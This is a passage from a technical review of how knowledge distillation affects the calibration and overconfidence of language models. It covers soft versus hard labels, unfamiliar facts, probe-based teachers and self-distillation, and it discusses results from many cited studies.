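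Keeping only five tokens per position may cause some of the overconfidence that the temperature then removes. The student receives no target for the rest of the vocabulary, so its loss is lowest when it assigns all the probability to the stored tokens. Where the five hold 95% of the teacher's probability, an unadjusted top probability of 0.60 becomes 0.63. Where they hold only 65%, 0.30 becomes 0.46.

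Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues tested this shortcut in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) and name Shum and colleagues' method as an example of it. Their students had 300 million parameters and learned from a teacher during pretraining. Students given only the teacher's top five probabilities had an ECE of 7.7%, compared with 0.7% for students given the full distribution and 1.2% for models trained without a teacher. The effect may differ, including in size, when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. But its direction agrees with the arithmetic, so a student given the full distribution might need less correction.

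### What the repair achieved

After the repair, OpenLlama's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, and its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 30.5%. As before, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives an upper limit on mean confidence, which was now 33.4%. The student had become well calibrated, though about 70% of its answers were still wrong.

OpenLlama's 2.2-point gain in accuracy may be due to chance. On 1,221 questions, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are unrelated. OpenLlama is also an unusually favourable case for calibration. Its miscalibration fell by 18.7 points here, while Shum and colleagues report an average reduction of 10 points across all their settings, in and out of domain. The average gain in accuracy across those settings was 2.3 points, close to OpenLlama's.

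The repaired student's usefulness depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures but ECE and accuracy do not. If the student gave about 31% confidence to every question, it would be well calibrated, but its confidence would not help a user choose which answers to keep. If it instead gave 90% to ten questions in a hundred and 24% to the other ninety, and was right at those rates, a user could rely on the ten confident answers and look elsewhere for the rest. In both cases, accuracy would be about 31% and ECE would be close to zero, but AUROC would differ.

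The temperature step explains only part of the fall in error from 21.6% to 2.9%. Plain soft labels, with no adjustment to the teacher, already removed much of the hard-label students' error. This fits the theory that copying a spread of probabilities pushes a student toward extreme predictions less than copying a single recorded token does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also supports this theory, as it found that students trained on the teacher's full distribution were calibrated against the actual text, while students trained on its top choice were not. Comparing the repaired student with the plain soft-label student is therefore the fair test of the temperature step.

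The comparison between hard and soft labels also changes the teacher. In the out-of-domain experiment, the hard-label students trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, while the soft-label students trained on the probabilities that a larger Llama-type model produced when reading those answers. Some of the benefit of soft labels may therefore come from the change of teacher. For example, the Llama teacher, which is smaller than text-davinci-003 and of the same type as the student, may be uncertain about facts that text-davinci-003 stated outright, and so teach the student a level of uncertainty that suits it better. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a hard-label student on answers sampled from the Llama teacher at temperature 1.

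Shum and colleagues combine their results in a "trust score", which is accuracy minus ECE. OpenLlama's score rises from 6.7 to 27.6, and better calibration accounts for 18.7 of the 20.9 points gained. They defend the score in an appendix, but weighting accuracy and ECE equally is arbitrary. A program that guesses at random among five options and always reports 20% confidence would score 20, three times the score of the hard-label student, even though the student is more accurate. A model with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 35% would score 25, less than OpenLlama's improved 27.6, although it answers twice as many questions correctly. Accuracy and ECE are more informative when reported separately, because someone who can recalibrate a model afterwards would prefer the more accurate one, while someone who can't might not.

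### The warning about private deployment

Shum and colleagues use OpenLlama's out-of-domain result to warn about private deployment, in which people or organisations run a model on their own hardware without monitoring by its developer. The concern is reasonable because a model tuned on general instructions will be used for tasks that its training data didn't include, and nobody outside the organisation will see how often it fails.

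Their evidence, though, comes from multiple-choice tests rather than observations of models in use, and the most striking figure behind their warning comes from the weakest of the three students. The repair improved OpenLlama's calibration, but an organisation that deployed the repaired model for questions like these would still get a wrong answer about seven times in ten. It would benefit from the better calibration only if its software used the token probabilities, for example to send low-confidence questions to a person. Someone reading the answers in a chat window would see the same kind of text as before. Because the test covered only option letters, it doesn't show whether the repaired student words its answers more cautiously.

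### Missing comparisons

The out-of-domain table doesn't include the untuned base model, so it can't show how much of OpenLlama's 21.6% was present before fine-tuning on Alpaca. The base model may already have been overconfident on CommonsenseQA, or it may have been well calibrated and fine-tuning caused all of the overconfidence.

An earlier experiment nearly provides this control. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from LLaMA-7B, the Llama 1 model that Shum and colleagues also used. They fine-tuned one copy on Alpaca and another on the same number of examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of instructions and answers written by volunteers. They trained each copy for three passes, as in the later study, and then measured its ECE on three tasks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; predicting the first token of a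 name in Wikipedia text; and predicting the next token in general text.

Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and Alpaca worsened it most. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so it doesn't explain the rise in ECE. On MMLU, the copy trained on human-written answers was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, possibly because it had learned to follow the question format, but its calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes. This pattern matches the prediction that repeated passes lead a model to memorise recorded answers and become overconfident.

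Zhu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, calibration often changed by only about 0.001 between passes over the training data, while full fine-tuning made it visibly worse. Both methods used the same training text, so the teacher's answers can't be the only cause of the worse calibration. How far training moves the model from its pretrained state also matters.

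Training on Alpaca damages calibration more than training on the human-written OpenAssistant set, but the experiment doesn't establish whether this is because a model wrote Alpaca's answers or because they are less varied. Zhu and colleagues suggest the lack of variety, though they admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. Alpaca was built from 175 example tasks, so many of its answers resemble one another, while thousands of volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. When the researchers mapped the meanings of the answers, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. If the explanation is right, a more varied set of model-written answers might do less harm.

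Results from later models show how misleading a comparison can be when it omits the base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares seven pretrained models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their developers' instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options. The pretrained models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07, and the tuned versions had an ECE of 0.33 to 0.66. Accuracy rose or fell by no more than 3 points.

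The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is a useful comparison for OpenLlama. Before tuning, it answered 27.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.02, so low accuracy on hard questions doesn't by itself produce a large calibration error. After tuning, its accuracy was 29.8% and its ECE was 0.64. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 94%. By this measure, a small model from 2025 could be much more overconfident than the 2023 student that prompted the warning. But developers' tuning often involves much more than one round of copying answers, so these figures can't be used to estimate Alpaca's effect on OpenLlama.

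*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds a smaller average effect in six other pairs of models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the fixed markers around each message, raised ECE by another 2.7. Prompt format can account for part of the measured calibration error, which is a reason to test the base and tuned models with the same format.

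A second gap in the design affects the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The in-domain models trained on single-letter human answers, while the out-of-domain students trained on a model's answers, mostly sentences or paragraphs, and on about five times as many examples. The 11.1-point penalty for OpenLlama therefore combines the effects of domain, label source, answer format and amount of data, which cannot be separated.

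Two further training sets would help separate the effects of label source and domain. One would pair CommonsenseQA's training questions with a teacher's answers, changing the label source but not the domain. The other would use human-written general instructions, changing the domain without introducing a teacher. Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant model resembles the second, but they tested it on MMLU, so its results can't be placed in the same table.

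### Confidence in a single letter

These results from Shum and colleagues all concern answers one token long. A student trained on CommonsenseQA learns to answer with a letter, but one trained on Alpaca may be more likely to begin a sentence. Suppose the Alpaca student gives the letter A a probability of 0.05, each of the other four letters 0.01, and the remaining 0.91 to words such as "The". If the test considers only the letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the student's confidence in A becomes 0.05/0.09, or 56%, even though it had only a 5% chance of responding with that letter.

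The multiple-choice format may also have lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which had only been pretrained, scored barely above chance on MMLU whatever their size. They suggest that models not trained to follow instructions struggle to understand such questions. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, but most of its instructions are not multiple-choice questions. Some of OpenLlama's errors may therefore reflect trouble matching an answer to its letter rather than missing knowledge.

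*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) compared several definitions of confidence and calibration error and found that the apparent effect of tuning varied in complex ways with the combination used. Under the strictest combination, which limits overlap between the answer options and takes the confidence in every option into account, calibration got worse after tuning in every model and on every task. This makes it less likely that the damage is only an artefact of reading option letters. It doesn't show that the same errors appear in long written answers, where a student can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next.

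### Later tests

No one seems to have published a full replication of Shum and colleagues' study. Anshumann and colleagues tested the top-five shortcut, but in pretraining and with much smaller students. The closest parallel to the overall result is in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), which reports students' results on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems.

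The teacher in that experiment had a mean confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities had a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 26.6%, close to OpenLlama's figures after hard-label training. A second student was trained on soft labels from a probe, a small network trained to predict the answer from the teacher's internal activations. The probe's confidence of 52% was close to its accuracy of 50.3%, and the student trained on its labels had a mean confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%.

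As in the 2024 comparison, better-calibrated labels brought the student's confidence much closer to its accuracy, but the student was still wrong about seven times in ten. Here, however, the overconfident student had trained on soft labels, which had helped in the 2024 comparison. Soft labels can only be as well calibrated as their source, and this teacher was overconfident by almost 30 points. The probe's predictions were also more accurate than the teacher's own output, so the student trained on them may have benefited from better answers as well as better probabilities. These students were tested on the task they had trained for, so the experiment does not show how they would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

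Kim and colleagues report that student text classifiers have a lower ECE under changed test conditions when their teachers are calibrated. For agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes whether calibration carries over to smaller students as "largely untested". A small student agent can reach situations that its teacher would have avoided or handled easily, and a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will then be too high.

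## Experiments that vary what the teacher knows and how sure it is

Researchers can test whether a teacher makes its student overconfident by changing the teacher and keeping the student the same. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA 7B on answers from LLaMA 7B itself and another on answers from the larger LLaMA 13B. Both copies trained on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that lists the accepted answers to each question, and then answered 17,524 other questions from it.

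Wee and Baghdadi checked every training answer against TriviaQA's answer list, kept the right ones, and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". Neither student was therefore trained on a teacher's wrong answers, except for a few where TriviaQA itself was mistaken. The two data sets differed in which questions had an answer. LLaMA 13B knows more, so its data should contain more facts that the student lacks. If the missing-facts argument is right, a student trained on that data will guess more.

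| Training passes | Wrong answers, 7B data | Wrong answers, 13B data | Accuracy when answering, 7B data | Accuracy when answering, 13B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 91.6% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 93.9% | 86.8% |

The student trained on the 13B data gave more wrong answers than the other student after every pass, 125% more on average, and 11% more right answers. After the fifth pass it attempted 49% of the questions, compared with 40% for the other student. As a share of all test questions, the increase in wrong answers looks smaller, from 2.4% to 6.5%.

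The number of refusals in the training data is a simpler explanation than missing facts. As Wee and Baghdadi point out, LLaMA 13B failed on fewer training questions, so its data contained fewer refusals. A student trained on fewer refusals may answer more readily whether or not the training answers contain facts it lacks. The counts fit this explanation fairly well. Summed over the five passes, the student trained on the 13B data gave 3,935 more right answers and 3,937 more wrong ones, as would happen if it had started answering questions it had an even chance of getting right. If it had mostly learned to invent answers, far fewer of the extra ones should have been right, because a blind guess at a trivia question is rarely correct.

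The share of correct answers among the extra ones varies widely, though, from 71% after the first pass to 15% after the third, so no single row of the table deserves much weight. The experiment removes inherited errors but doesn't separate the effect of missing facts from that of fewer refusals. It measures how often the student abstains but provides no probabilities, so expected calibration error (ECE) can't be computed. It also tests the student only on the kind of question it was trained on.

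### Which questions carry the refusals

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) kept the number of refusals the same and changed which questions were paired with them. This comparison helps to separate the two explanations.

One experiment measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. One training set paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" and the rest with the correct answer. Another had the same number of refusals but assigned them regardless of familiarity. The model trained on the first set refused more often as test questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second refused at about the same rate regardless of familiarity.

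It therefore matters which questions get refusals in the training data, as well as how many do. In a larger teacher's data, the refusals fall on questions the teacher can't answer, and the student may be unable to answer many others. But the labels in this experiment came from an answer key, and its two sets differ more than the 7B and 13B data do. Two models from the same family probably fail on many of the same questions, so LLaMA 13B's refusals would still partly match what LLaMA 7B can't answer. The experiment makes the missing-facts explanation more credible but doesn't show how much of the 125% that explanation accounts for.

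"Unfamiliar" here describes facts missing from the model's pretraining. It does not mean out of domain, because Kang and colleagues drew their test and fine-tuning questions from the same collection.

Their explanation resembles the earlier argument about the chemist's birthplace. For unfamiliar questions, the model learns the single set of probabilities that gives the lowest loss across all of them, which they call an intelligent "blind guess":

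$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

where *s*ᵢ is the recorded answer to example *i* and 𝓛 is the loss. With cross-entropy, the best *P* is simply the frequency of each answer.

One experiment used the multiple-choice exam MMLU to test how the answers to unfamiliar training questions affect a model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each letter, and those from the model trained on the second set approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

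Suppose the correct letters in a test are spread evenly. The first model's blind guess has a confidence of 25% and is right 25% of the time, so it is calibrated. The second model's guess is also right 25% of the time but has a confidence of 50%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. Missing facts don't necessarily distort token probabilities, but they will if the answers to unfamiliar training questions are less varied than the true answers. A teacher that overuses a few stock answers could produce such data.

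Kang and colleagues found the same default behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining to answer earned −3 points in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than declining in the first version but worse in the second. In the second version, answering scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly declined.

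### Facts the model has to learn

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built from the Wikidata database of facts, and had the untuned model answer each one many times with ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers including Louisiana and Texas, but never the correct one, Hubbard County.

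They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown examples were clearly harmful.

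In the most extreme case, the training set contained only unknown facts. When training stopped early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about facts it had reliably known before, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8% correctly. A model trained only on facts it already knew well went from 98.7% to 98.4% over the same period, so repeated passes alone did not cause the loss.

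Gekhman and colleagues summarised their runs with a linear formula for test accuracy in percent,

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points. They also tested seven kinds of factual question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The coefficients there were 3.2 and −3.0, so the same half costs about 1.5 points. The harm reaches other kinds of question but is smaller there.

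These experiments isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, because the answers came from a database and didn't vary in quality. But they measure only accuracy, not confidence. A drop in accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8% would widen the overconfidence gap by about 40 points if confidence stayed the same, and by less if confidence also fell.

They also suggest that a developer who makes only a few passes over a teacher's answers may avoid most of this damage, although passes are hard to compare across models and learning rates. Wee and Baghdadi's two students already differed after one pass, which is probably too early for memorised facts to have done much harm. This is another reason to suspect that the number or placement of refusals caused the difference.

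Later work examined probabilities directly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a 2025 result by Sun and colleagues: after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A student that has learned that the chemist was born in Graz might then give "Graz" too much probability in questions about other people. The blind-guess account doesn't predict this, since a guess based on frequencies would not favour a recently learned city so strongly. The paper that summarises this result also criticises the earlier studies for mixing types of knowledge in the same training set and concentrating on short factual questions.

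### Soft labels from a probe

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, the algebra experiment from March 2026, Brown and Russell varied how sure the teacher was by reading its answer from inside the model.

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final step converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small separate network that predicts something from hidden states, in this case the correct option. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers per token. Brown and Russell joined the hidden states for the last token of the question from all the layers, which gives the probe 100,352 inputs. They left the teacher unchanged, trained the probe on questions with known answers, and used the probe's probabilities as soft labels for the student.

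A probe trained this way should be roughly calibrated on similar questions, because its loss compares it with the truth rather than with another model's answers. This was the case on the AQuA-RAT problems, where the probe's confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy, while the teacher's own output was overconfident by almost 30. The student trained on the teacher's output was overconfident by 21.4 points, and the student trained on the probe's labels by 6.1.

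The two students had the same architecture and training questions, so the labels must account for most of this difference. It is the clearest evidence in these experiments that overconfident labels make an overconfident student, though it doesn't isolate calibration completely, because the probe was also more accurate than the teacher. Brown and Russell trained another student on a fine-tuned version of the teacher, which was 52.3% accurate, slightly better than the probe. That student was right 27.8% of the time. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate teacher is enough to narrow the gap.

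The student's remaining gap of 6.1 points was larger than the probe's gap of 1.7. Its confidence was 16.5 points lower than the probe's, but its accuracy was 20.9 points lower. So a nearly calibrated source can still produce a mildly overconfident student, perhaps because the student is small or because it was trained for three passes over only about 2,000 questions.

This student is very different from a modern small language model. It has 86 million parameters and chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Its training combined the soft labels with the answer key, which had 30% of the weight. A student trained on the answer key alone was right 29.3% of the time, so the probe's labels added almost nothing to accuracy. The probe-taught student's lead in accuracy over the ordinary one was 2.8 points with five random starts, but 0.9 points in a separate comparison with three. The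 difference in their overconfidence, about 15 points, is much larger than these fluctuations.

### Making the teacher less sure

In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim and colleagues came closer to changing the teacher's confidence alone. Their models classify short texts, such as the customer messages to a bank in Banking77, which cover 77 kinds of request. Kim and colleagues retrained the teacher with a bonus for spreading its probability across categories when it was wrong or unsure. This teacher was slightly less accurate than the usual one, but its students were better.

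A second step, which they call wrong-mass clipping, checks the teacher's top answer against the answer key and, if it is wrong, moves some of its probability to the right answer. If the teacher gives 0.8 to a wrong category and 0.1 to the right one, their settings move 0.4 across, leaving 0.4 on the wrong category and 0.5 on the right one. The label now favours the right answer, so this step improves the teacher's accuracy as well as its calibration.

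Kim and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together on Banking77, using AUROC to measure how well a student's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC was 0.83 with ordinary soft labels, 0.90 with the retrained teacher alone, 0.88 with clipping alone and 0.92 with both. The retrained teacher was less sure than the original but no more accurate, so here its lower certainty caused the rise from 0.83 to 0.90.

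The paper also reports the ECE for wrong answers only. Since the accuracy of wrong answers is zero in every bin, this number is the student's mean confidence when it is wrong. On Banking77 it was 0.28 for the student trained with the paper's method and between 0.75 and 0.86 for students trained by three other methods. On AG News, which has only four categories, it was 0.80, no better than the 0.79 of the best other method. A low value does not prove that a student is well calibrated, because a student that is unsure of everything would also score well. The AUROC figures suggest that the student was not unsure of everything on Banking77.

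To test unfamiliar inputs, Kim and colleagues trained on Banking77 and checked whether confidence could separate its messages from those in other collections. With messages from MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, their student achieved an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.958 for the next best result. This test measures whether the student is less confident on unfamiliar messages, but not whether its confidence on them matches its accuracy.

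Image classifiers show a similar dependence on the teacher's calibration. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two types of student on each of 17 teachers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy, and the teacher's accuracy for 56% to 68%. Softening the teacher's probabilities with temperature scaling, which does not change its accuracy, raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points in six pairs of related models. These results concern the students' accuracy, not their calibration.

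They also give a reason why an overconfident teacher is a poor source of soft labels. Suppose its probabilities are a mixture, with a share *k* of the hard label and 1 − *k* of a calibrated distribution. If the training loss gives soft labels a weight of λ and hard labels a weight of 1 − λ, the hard label's effective weight becomes

$$1-\lambda+\lambda k.$$

With λ = 0.5 and *k* = 0.4, this gives 0.7, where the developer intended 0.5. Soft labels from a very sure teacher thus act like hard labels. The formula assumes that the teacher's excess confidence goes to the right answer, so it leaves out errors the student could inherit.

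### Evidence that soft labels help

Although overconfident teachers are a problem for soft-label distillation, the method can still improve calibration. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, found that many fine-tuned text classifiers were poorly calibrated, especially on out-of-domain text. They used distillation to correct this, training a student to match a teacher's uncertainty. On GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests, this was competitive out of domain with methods that need more computation, and it adds no computation when the model is in use. The result agrees with Shum and colleagues' finding that unadjusted soft labels removed much of the hard-label students' error.

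An earlier result from image classification is less encouraging. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) used an ensemble as the teacher, meaning a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. A student distilled in the ordinary way matched the teacher well on familiar kinds of image, but on unfamiliar kinds its uncertainty estimates were significantly worse and it was more overconfident than the teacher. This is consistent with the theory, because training only rewards the student for matching the teacher on the training inputs.

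The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. On unfamiliar inputs, the image study measured how widely the student spread its probabilities, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy. The text study also aimed for calibration from the start, while the image result comes from plain distillation, which the researchers treated as a baseline to improve on. Together, the studies suggest that a good teacher's uncertainty can carry over to new material but that the method doesn't guarantee it.

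*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning text-generating models on hard labels with fine-tuning them on a mixture of hard and soft labels. It used three teacher-student pairs from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. All trained on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and then summarised news articles. An automatic checker scored whether each article supported its summary.

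| Student | Supported, hard labels | Supported, best soft-label setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 77.6% |

These figures are for BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. On longer summaries of other news, the gains were between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The results varied by up to 1.7 points depending on the learning rate and batch size, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. A second automatic measure, based on the model's attention to the article, fell for both Llama students in some tests.

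Nguyen and colleagues justify their method by saying that hard labels cause overconfidence, but these scores measure faithfulness to a text, not calibration. A student can add an unsupported detail with low confidence, or a supported one with high confidence. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels, because the hard-label students had no teacher. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a well-calibrated teacher and that a student may inherit a poor teacher's faults.

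### Why some teachers produce failing students

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, ACL 2026) examines why distillation sometimes makes a student worse. It compares small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with larger ones from the same families and describes five "traps".

When training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's over the whole vocabulary, very common words that are improbable in the context, such as "the", can dominate the comparison. Zhan and colleagues argue that this pushes the student to copy useless details. Yet Anshumann and colleagues found that students were much worse calibrated when they saw only the teacher's top five tokens. The rest of the distribution may contribute little to choosing the right answer but still be necessary for calibrated probabilities.

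Two other traps concern how informative the training signal is. In mathematics, teacher and student agree on most tokens and differ at a few points where the reasoning could branch, so a method that treats all tokens alike trains mostly on unimportant ones. Scoring whole answers avoids some of that noise but discards the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student didn't choose. A fourth trap is that some of these scores become numerically very unstable when the teacher writes the text.

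The fifth trap, and the one most directly related to overconfidence, is that teachers can prefer wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from the student and compared how the teacher scored the right and wrong ones. A teacher choosing at random would prefer a wrong answer half the time. On CommonsenseQA, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher did so on 39% of questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of specialist questions, the rate for Qwen3 teachers rose with size, from 60% at 8 billion parameters to 66% at 32 billion. A student that learns from such scores can therefore become more confident in wrong answers, and using a larger teacher does not always prevent this.

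To test whether these traps cause failure, Zhan and colleagues retrained teachers to be easier or harder to learn from. They call this "calibration", meaning adjusting how close the teacher's probabilities are to those of a small reference model, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A Gemma teacher made harder to learn from answered 79.1% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, about the same as the original's 78.6%. Its student's accuracy fell from 68.9% before distillation to 27.6% after. A student of the easier teacher reached 71.0%.

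The collapse shows that a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of what its students will learn. But the teacher was deliberately built to cause the collapse, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary teachers do similar harm. The measured traps also don't explain every case. On MMLU-Pro, the altered Qwen3 teacher preferred wrong answers on 47.2% of questions and the original on 47.6%, but the altered teacher's student was right only 12% of the time, compared with 46% for a student of the original.

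Zhan and colleagues describe the failing students as making fluent, false statements, and they attribute this to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. They suggest that the teacher acquired it in reinforcement learning that rewarded guessing, but they report no ECE to test this hypothesis. Their main evidence of overconfidence is that the right answer often appears among a student's 16 samples without being the most common one. If confidence means agreement among samples, this disagreement points to lower confidence. Each answer may still sound certain, as the theory predicts for a student that lacks the fact.

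Some failing students had the opposite problem. They reached a correct intermediate answer but had not learned to stop there, so they began to check it with a phrase such as "Wait, let me verify" and then switched to a wrong one. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher the same partial responses to continue, it kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time.

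## Experiments with reasoning traces and on-policy distillation

Many small models now write several pages of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student trained on its teacher's traces may copy how the teacher expresses doubt as well as how it solves problems. On-policy distillation normally needs a larger teacher to score the student's traces throughout training.

In a version that needs fewer resources, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra material, such as the correct solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed", and puts the literature on this method at more than two hundred works.

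### A teacher that sees the solution

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether this training makes a model overconfident. They used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on four-option chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must read a software tool's documentation and write the correct request. The model ends each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", so all their results concern stated confidence.

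They tried two forms of the training. In SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), the teacher copy sees a correct example answer from the data set. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), the model attempts each question several times, a checker picks out a correct attempt, and the teacher copy sees that attempt. Either way, the student sees only the question *x* and writes an answer *y*, and training reduces

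$$\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where *z* is the extra material and *y*₍<t₎ is the answer up to token *t*. This is called the reverse KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first. The sum includes the confidence line. A teacher that has just read the solution gives nearly all its probability there to figures close to 1.0, and the student learns to write the same figures without having seen the solution.

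Zhang and colleagues support this account with three propositions. They write μ(*x*) for the student's chance of answering correctly and μ_T(*x*, *z*) for the teacher's chance once it has read the material.

Their "information gap" proposition assumes that the material carries some information, beyond the question, about whether the answer will be right, so the teacher's chance of success can't be worked out from the question alone. Suppose half of the hints raise that chance to 0.7 and the other half are misleading and lower it to 0.1. Without seeing the hint, the best prediction by squared error is 0.4, which is also the student's success rate. A student that learned this prediction would be calibrated, so the information gap alone doesn't produce overconfidence.

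The "optimism bias" proposition assumes that the material shown to the teacher never lowers the average chance of success on a question and raises it on some. The teacher is then right more often than the student on average. Removing the misleading hints from the example leaves only those that give the teacher a 0.7 chance of success, so a student that copied the teacher's confidence would state 0.7 and be right 40% of the time. This conclusion does little more than restate the assumption, but the assumption is realistic because developers deliberately show the teacher correct solutions.

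The "entropy collapse" proposition concerns how widely the teacher spreads its probability. Entropy measures this spread and is zero when only one continuation is possible. If the material *Z* carries information about which reasoning *A* to write, then

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X),$$

where *H* is entropy and *I* is the information that *Z* adds. Since *I* is positive, the material lowers the average entropy. Zhang and colleagues infer that a student trained to match these narrower distributions becomes too sure of its own tokens.

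The equation doesn't establish this, because the result depends on how training combines the teacher's different predictions. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, equally often, depending on material missing from the student's input. Under forward KL, which puts the teacher's probabilities first, the student's best value is the plain average, 0.70. Under reverse KL it is 0.75, so reverse KL does push the student towards extremes, though only slightly in this case. The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for the confidence line. If the teacher always writes 1.0 there, the student's best response is 1.0 in both directions.

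The propositions compare the teacher with the student at a single point in training. They don't predict whether the gap between the student's confidence and accuracy will grow, because training also raises the student's success rate.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Before training, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on the chemistry questions was 0.897, and its accuracy was 31.0%, not far above guessing. After SDFT, its mean stated confidence rose to 0.972 and its accuracy to 49.1%. Its overconfidence gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.587 to 0.486.

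| Model and task | Stated confidence, untuned | After SDFT | After SDPO | Gap in points, untuned | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.935 | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.949 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

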